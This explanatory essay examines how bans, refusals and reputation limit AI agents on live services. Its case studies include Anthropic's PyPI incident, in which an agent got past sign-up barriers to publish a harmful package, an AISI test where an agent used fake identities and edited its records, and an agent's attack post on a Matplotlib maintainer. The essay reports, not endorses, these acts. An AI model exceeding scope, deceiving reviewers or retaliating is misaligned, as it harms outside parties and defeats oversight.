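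The 50% horizon is a reasonable guide when failures have little consequence, because an agent needs only two attempts per success on average. If each failure closes an account that costs $200 to replace, an agent that succeeds half the time spends $200 on replacements per success, while one that succeeds 80% of the time spends $50. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide when failures are punished, although it may still overstate what an agent can do. An agent with an 80% success rate that loses its only account after any failure has an 11% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. It would need to succeed on about 99% of tasks to have a 90% chance of completing all ten.

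None of these tests of AI agents includes a ban that lasts from one attempt to the next. ImpasseBench comes closest, because six of its obstacles stay in place for the whole run. But the agent doesn't cause them by failing, and the next run starts with a new copy. BACKDROP records a double payment, then restores the money before the next try.

Lasting bans would increase the number of attempts a test needs. If failures carry over, the tenth attempt depends on the previous nine, so collecting 100 comparable histories of up to ten attempts each could require 1,000 attempts.

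The effect of a ban could also be estimated from existing records, without running new tests. ImpasseBench's recorded runs include the calls that the environment refused, so researchers could count how many agents a service would have excluded after three refusals, or after ten. The count would only be an estimate, because an agent that knew about the ban might have stopped sooner.

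## AI agents on live services

On a live service, a ban normally outlasts the attempt that caused it. A few organisations have deliberately run agents on services that could ban them and published the results. Other cases became public only because something went wrong. The planned projects are better evidence of how often services stop agents, because their organisers watched from the start and reported failures too.

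### The AI Village

Sage, the organisation behind the website AI Digest, runs the AI Village, where models from several developers pursue open-ended goals. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025, from raising money for charity to building a following on the newsletter site Substack. Each agent had a computer, internet access, Google's office tools and a group chat with the others. In October, the organisers lengthened the agents' working day from three hours to four.

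One early agent, OpenAI's o1, had the job of promoting the group's work on Reddit. It first tried to earn karma, the points other users award for good comments, so that it could post in the forums it wanted to reach. Earning karma first is a practical version of the newcomer dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* says Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot before it could post in those forums. The organisers replaced it with a newer model, o3, on day 13.

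The earlier formulas don't fit this case well because they treat exclusion as the result of a failed attempt. Reddit suspended o1 because it was an automated agent, so a more skilful agent might have lost the account just as quickly.

A Gemini model lost access to its Google account, and its attempt to recover it caused the loss of its Twitter account. On day 83, the model's clicks stopped registering, and by the next day it was also locked out of Google. It asked Google for help on Twitter and accidentally included its password in the post. Twitter immediately suspended the model's account, according to AI Digest. The two companies don't appear to have shared any records.

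In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty, and they spent three days building a tool to help people find benefits. After their Reddit campaign was blocked, they emailed more than 50 nonprofits and received no replies. They spent their last day trying to correct a two-space error in a file, but login failures and interface faults kept them from uploading the fix. AI Digest warns that this account may contain errors because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it. If it is right, getting no replies from 50 recipients would still be consistent with a true reply rate of up to about 6%, so the agents couldn't tell whether the campaign had no chance of working or had just been unlucky.

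People contributed to the agents' successes. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity while human visitors took an active part in the chat. When the agents then chose to write an interactive story, the organisers hinted that this was a modest ambition. The agents combined the story with a suggestion from Twitter and decided to hold an event for 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that o3 invented a budget that didn't exist and began looking for a venue.

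The models improved a good deal during the year. Those from spring 2025 made up contact lists, abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets and sometimes gave up, while those from the following winter stayed on task and persisted through setbacks. This persistence may not lead to fewer bans. An agent that gives up after two refusals can't trigger a limit of five, so the later agents may lose more accounts even as they finish more tasks.

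### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it could lose money. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The first phase lasted a month, according to The Decoder. Under the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

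The shop lost money, largely because the agent sold goods below cost and gave discounts. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. If a shop earns $1 on each drink, it has to sell 50 drinks to make up for one cube sold at a $50 loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, largely eliminated loss-making weeks while the business expanded to New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. Like checking for a completed payment before retrying, this instruction made the agent look up information before doing something that could lose money.

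Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A wallet that requires two signatures would have a similar weakness if two copies of one model signed.

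People often stepped in. The agents couldn't make payments, so a person checked every purchase, and the results can't show how many bad orders the agents would have placed alone. Staff also stocked the shelves. When the agents were about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance, an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another time, the shopkeeper announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

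The shop's customers were also unusually forgiving. They were Anthropic employees who tested it for months and found its mistakes entertaining, whereas ordinary customers might have gone elsewhere.

### The PyPI incident

An unplanned incident gives a more detailed record of an agent working through a series of barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

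In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions set no limits on where it could look. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The model decided to publish a package on PyPI because it expected its target to install the package.

To publish anything, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money, including looking for cryptocurrency, but all of them failed. It eventually registered by another route and published three versions of the package. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, with a timeline of the agent's 1,881 actions.

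| Actions | What the agent was doing |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a harmful package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and briefly for money |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package |
| 1456–1560 | Collected login details and used them on a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second harmful package |

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's scanner leaked its login details in the process, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. The agent kept running after the removal and was preparing another package when its session timed out.

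The agent clearly put a lot of effort into getting past the barriers. It took about 1,326 actions, or 70% of the run, to get from its decision to the start of publication. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If this one fell in that range and its actions were evenly spaced, the search for an email address, a phone number and money took between two and a half and nine hours. Anthropic notes that a human participant would probably have realised from the lengths involved that this was no longer an exercise.

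But no barrier was final, because failure at one did not count against the agent at the next. An email provider that turned it away did not warn other providers, and its failure to get money did not lead PyPI to scrutinize it more. In the earlier model, ℓ (the chance that one exclusion closes off the alternatives too) was close to zero. If 50 services each independently refuse such an applicant 95% of the time, it has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. If the first refusal applied at all of them, the chance would be 5%.

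If each of the 1,326 actions had carried even a one in 1,000 chance of a ban that applied on every service, the agent would have had only about a 27% chance of reaching publication. But shared bans would also hurt honest people, because someone whom one email provider wrongly refused could be refused by all the others.

Persistence also cost the agent nothing, because Anthropic paid for its computing. An agent that had to pay for its own would have had a reason to stop. At an assumed 20 cents an action, $100 would have covered 500 actions after the decision to publish, running out at about the end of the search for a phone number, and $300 would have been enough to reach publication.

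### What the agent took the barriers to be

In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation. Such an agent would have had little reason to worry about bans or victims, and might have treated each refusal as another problem to solve. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was fake.

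In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the simpler explanation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies classified 79% as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's output had clearly identified only 1% as probably real. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they gave the model stronger signs of a real environment just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model stopped publishing by the original route only when it saw an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for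 a simulated place to publish instead. Anthropic used AI graders for much of this work and advises caution about the exact percentages.

Reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. The agent stopped 90% of the time when a message restricting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. A website's warning may lose its effect in the same way if the agent sees it once and then keeps working.

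The information in a refusal can matter too. In another of the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It acknowledged that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. At least for this model, explaining a refusal may be a stronger deterrent than returning a bare error.

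Anthropic's tests of its blocking software suggest a similar difference between models. The software would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which was also blocked, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. A lockout after a few refusals would therefore catch Mythos 5 quickly on a single service, but would do less if the model could move to another service.

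Some of the persistence came from how the tests worked. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was faulty. The model tried to give up seven more times, then broke into an outside organisation's machine. An internal research model kept going after its target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed that run with an option to end the task without penalty, the model used that option every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The handover tool in ImpasseBench also reduced pointless persistence, though less completely.

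Newer models do better, but not reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. At 30%, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one such action. Each time the newer models acted harmfully, they had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real service.

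### Failures that nobody publishes

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached an outside organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate does not measure an agent's chance of getting past real barriers, because most of the other runs may never have tried to leave the exercise. The search missed the fourth incident, so Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The scan did not include a separate incident that AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

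These searches covered internet access and harm, not agents rejected at sign-up. If all 1,881 of Mythos 5's actions had been failed attempts to open an account, there would have been no victim to notify and probably no public report.

Selective reporting can make barriers look much weaker than they are. Suppose 1,000 agents try to open an account and ten succeed. If half of the successes and one in 1,000 of the failures become public, readers will hear about five successes and one failure. The success rate among the published cases would be 83%, although the true rate is 1%.

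The services themselves may lack the information to correct this account. Of the three organisations in the July report, the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. A company that blocks a sign-up may record only that its software stopped a bot, without knowing whether the bot was an AI agent or a simple script.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that wrote and edited articles until Wikipedia's volunteer editors caught it and banned it. The ban stopped Tom from contributing to Wikipedia but not from blogging, and it then published several posts complaining about the ban. Without those posts, few people would have heard of the case.

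*168 Cycles Blocked*, a self-published post by blazov, gives a rare account of a quiet failure by an agent that ran for roughly 33 days. Nine of the agent's 41 goals (22%) were stuck because it could not get the accounts or keys it needed. The obstacles included CAPTCHAs and sign-up pages that worked only in a browser. This is plausible, given how often CAPTCHAs defeated agents in MBZUAI's test, but nobody appears to have checked the report independently. The 22% counts goals, not attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the success rates in controlled tests.

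For a more reliable estimate, researchers would need to choose the agents, services and goals in advance and publish every result. If 300 independent attempts to open an account all failed, they could say with about 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 1%. They could not determine the rate by publishing only the attempts that led to an incident, even if there were 300 of them.

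## People who will not be asked twice

When an agent's request needs a person's approval, a refusal can last much longer than a rate limit. A server treats the next request like any other once the wait is over, but someone who has received three confusing emails from an agent will remember them and may ignore a fourth, even if it is clear. They may also warn colleagues, or change the rules so that nobody can make such requests.

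People can also tolerate some errors that software rejects. A supplier can usually work out what a misspelled order means, but a login page rejects a password with one wrong letter.

Suppose an agent wants someone to fund a project, and each person it asks has a 2% chance of agreeing and will never consider a second request. If only one person can provide the money, the agent's chance of success is 2%. If it can ask 200 strangers in turn, its chance is 98%, because each refusal rules out only one of them. But that holds only if the strangers don't talk to each other. If one refusal in 50 leads to a warning that reaches everyone else, the chance falls to about 50%, by the earlier formula p/(p + q).

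### Trust after a broken promise

How long people hold a breach of trust against someone depends partly on whether that person also lied. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested this with a seven-round game. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

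The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, thought the partner was another player, but the researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a false message that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9, some an apology, some both and some neither.

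Participants who had lost out but heard no lies eventually trusted the partner again. The paper's long-run estimates imply that, if the game had continued, those who received no promise or apology would have passed the money about 89% of the time. The figure was only 52% for participants who had both lost out and heard lies, even though the partner had otherwise treated the two groups the same in every round.

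When there had been no lies, the promise raised the share of participants who passed the money in the third round by 58 percentage points, compared with about seven points after lies. In the long run the promise made no significant difference, because a series of fair rounds restored as much trust without it. The apology alone had no significant effect at any stage. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest it might have worked better with an explanation or an offer to repay the money.

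Lying was profitable at first. A partner who lied and made no later promise or apology would have earned $12.92 a round in the first two rounds, $4.62 more than one who sent no messages, for a total gain of $9.24. But the liar would have earned $7.56 less over the next four rounds and, at the long-run rates, would have been behind overall by the end of the seventh.

A liar who found a new victim every two rounds could keep earning $12.92 a round, while a partner who always returned half the money would earn at most $9 a round. Lying would lose this advantage if finding each new victim cost more than $7.84, the difference over two rounds, or if warnings reduced the share of strangers who passed the money from 72% to 50%.

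The participants thought they were dealing with a person, so people might react differently to an AI agent. They might forgive software more easily because they don't suspect bad intentions, or less easily because they expect it to repeat the mistake. An agent can also seem dishonest when it is merely wrong. In Lia and Dipta's tests, agents usually reported success even when they had failed. Someone who discovers that such a report is false has much the same experience as the participants who were lied to.

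The experiment probably makes trust look easier to repair than it usually is. Participants saw what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money, so they could watch its behaviour improve without risk. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this helped trust recover. Outside the laboratory, someone who has blocked an agent's emails will never see that the later ones are better.

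### The maintainer who refused

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a maintainer during a security test at AISI.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI incident, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

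In the most serious case, the agent proposed harmful code to a public project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

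AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it judged that agents had nearly succeeded in several cases, and that human vigilance had stopped them rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Careful review is less reliable against an agent that can keep trying. If a reviewer catches 95% of harmful changes and an agent proposes 20, each under a different name, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. But the reviewer may become more careful after catching the first one. If they then catch 99.5% of the rest, the chance falls to 14%. A maintainer who warns other projects could make their reviewers more careful before the agent's first attempt there.

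Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These figures are a poor guide to how often such actions would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents used things it had left behind for them. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't finish the task within its intended scope, although agents in other runs took unsanctioned actions even when they had the information they needed.

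Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks the word "rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because similar behaviour has appeared in several developers' models. The test's design explains much of the hacking, but it explains the invented identities less well, since nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

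### The Matplotlib dispute

An agent's reaction to a refusal can do more damage than the refusal. On 10 February 2026, an agent called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. According to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, tests suggested that the change would make the code about 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project reserves some beginners' tasks for people, so better work would not have helped, just as it would not have prevented o1's suspension from Reddit.

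The agent responded with a blog post that attacked Shambaugh personally. It later published an apology, but the story had spread widely by the time its operator came forward.

The anonymous operator claimed to have given the agent very little supervision, mostly in replies of five to ten words, and not to have read the post before it appeared. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are his personal estimates, made without access to the agent's full records.

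The agent's written instructions may have contributed. They included "Don't stand down" and told it not to let people or other AI systems intimidate it. Persistence might help an agent get past a software fault, but a maintainer who has already explained a decision is likely to see it as harassment.

The refusal had prevented the agent from completing one task. After the post, Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and all its activity on GitHub stopped. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record of what had happened. That record would make it harder for the agent to return under the same name, but the operator could start again with another.

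### How curl changed its rules

Shambaugh dealt with one agent. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have received a flood of AI-generated reports about security flaws. They used to pay $500 to $10,000 for each real flaw, depending on how serious it was.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes two hours to assess, the maintainers' work per real flaw rises from 12 hours to between 40 and 60.

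Stenberg first tried milder measures. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans did little against people who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, but the reports kept coming. In January 2026, curl stopped paying anyone for reports.

Early data suggested this made little difference. Someone in Stenberg's audience said reports to their own project had risen by 600%, although it had never offered a reward. Curl had also moved its reporting to GitHub, which proved a mistake. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without payment.

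Then the reports improved. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a post by Stenberg, says the number of reports doubled again while the share describing real security flaws recovered to about 15–16%, almost the old rate of one in six. Nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. In a poll, people from dozens of other major projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The end of payments may have put off some careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving, so the two effects are hard to separate.

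Better reports did not save the maintainers much work. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or even days to assess, and good ones take longer. That summer, curl stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August. Customers with paid maintenance contracts could still get support during the break, according to Security.NL's *Curl accepteert een maand lang geen meldingen van beveiligingslekken*.

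In October, about ten new reports arrived each day over a weekend and the days that followed, which at two hours each meant 20 hours of work a day. Curl therefore decided that from 26 October, people would have to report less serious flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone could help to assess and describe them, and only serious ones would stay private. Stenberg (2026) attributes the change to the flood of reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, and notes that over 90% of reports in recent years had fallen below the new threshold.

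Curl also limited each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, attributes this to a steep rise in changes made with AI, which were uneven in quality and which their contributors sometimes didn't seem to understand. The limit applies whether or not a contributor uses AI. If a careful programmer has six fixes ready and each spends a week under review, the last one finishes after three weeks instead of one.

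Many people have told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He rejects this advice in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) because the reports are typically accurate, if too wordy, and ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users vulnerable. An agent that finds a real flaw can therefore still have its report considered, but even a reliable agent may wait a long time because thousands of other attempts have helped fill the queue.

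### Fifteen complaints in 5,000 emails

When Gmail users mark a message as spam, Google adds their complaints to the sender's record. That record affects where Gmail puts the sender's later messages, even those to people who never complained.

Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines a sender's spam rate as the percentage of messages reaching engaged recipients' inboxes that those recipients mark as spam. Google's *Email sender guidelines* tells senders to keep this rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender with 5,000 such messages in a day, five complaints reach the first threshold and 15 reach the second, even if the other 4,985 recipients have no objection.

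A sender can also reach the limit by bad luck, because Google calculates the rate daily. Suppose an agent sends 5,000 messages a day and each has an independent 0.2% chance of drawing a complaint. It averages ten complaints a day, but on about 8% of days it receives at least 15, which is a rate of 0.3% or more. Over 30 days, it has a 93% chance of reaching 0.3% at least once.

For bulk senders, user-reported spam rates above 0.1% make messages less likely to reach the inbox, and rates of 0.3% or more have a greater effect. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Google permanently classes a sender as a bulk sender if it sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours even once. In November 2025, Google began enforcing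 its requirements more strictly, including by rejecting messages.

An unsupervised agent could easily misread its spam rate. If Gmail puts most of the agent's messages in the spam folder, few people will see them or be able to report them as spam, so the rate may suddenly fall to zero. The agent might conclude that it had solved the problem and send more.

A sender could register a new web address for very little money, but it would still have to build up a record at that address. Google advises senders to start with a small number of messages to people who want them, and warns that suddenly doubling the volume could lead to limits or a worse reputation. A sender that started with 50 messages a day and sent 20% more each day would take 26 days to reach 5,000 a day. The wait is the main obstacle to replacing an address, as it is for Friedman and Resnick's newcomers.

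An agent's record may also reflect the behavior of other senders. Several senders may share one network address, and complaints about any of them can affect the delivery of messages from all of them.

### How many people are worth asking

An agent that gets only one chance with each person may still be able to fail with most of them, because there are so many people to try. The operators of the Storm botnet kept sending spam although almost none of it led to a purchase. If any customer will do, and people who refuse tell nobody, even an agent that annoys almost everyone can eventually make a sale.

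But many tasks need one particular person. An agent trying to change curl needs the approval of curl's maintainers, and Stenberg says the median open-source project has only one maintainer. If an agent alienates a sole maintainer, it can publish its own copy of the program, but it can't make existing users switch.

Lenders and employers fall between a sole maintainer and an unlimited supply of strangers. Suppose 12 lenders would consider a loan to an agent's business, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving it. The agent has a 72% chance of getting at least one loan. If the first refusal goes on a credit record that all the lenders check, and this cuts the chance of approval at each of the others to 2%, the agent's overall chance falls to 28%. Employers may know less, since one firm might never hear about an agent's failure at another unless it asks for a reference.

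A person who already trusts the agent is also worth more than a stranger. Google says that messages are less likely to go to spam when the recipient has the sender in their contacts, and a regular customer may keep buying for years. Suppose a regular customer spends $50 a month for three years, or $1,800, while a stranger spends $50 once. Replacing one regular customer then takes 36 new buyers, and if 2% of strangers say yes, the agent has to contact 1,800 people to find them. If it emails them all on the same day and every message reaches an engaged recipient's inbox, six complaints would push it past Gmail's upper limit.
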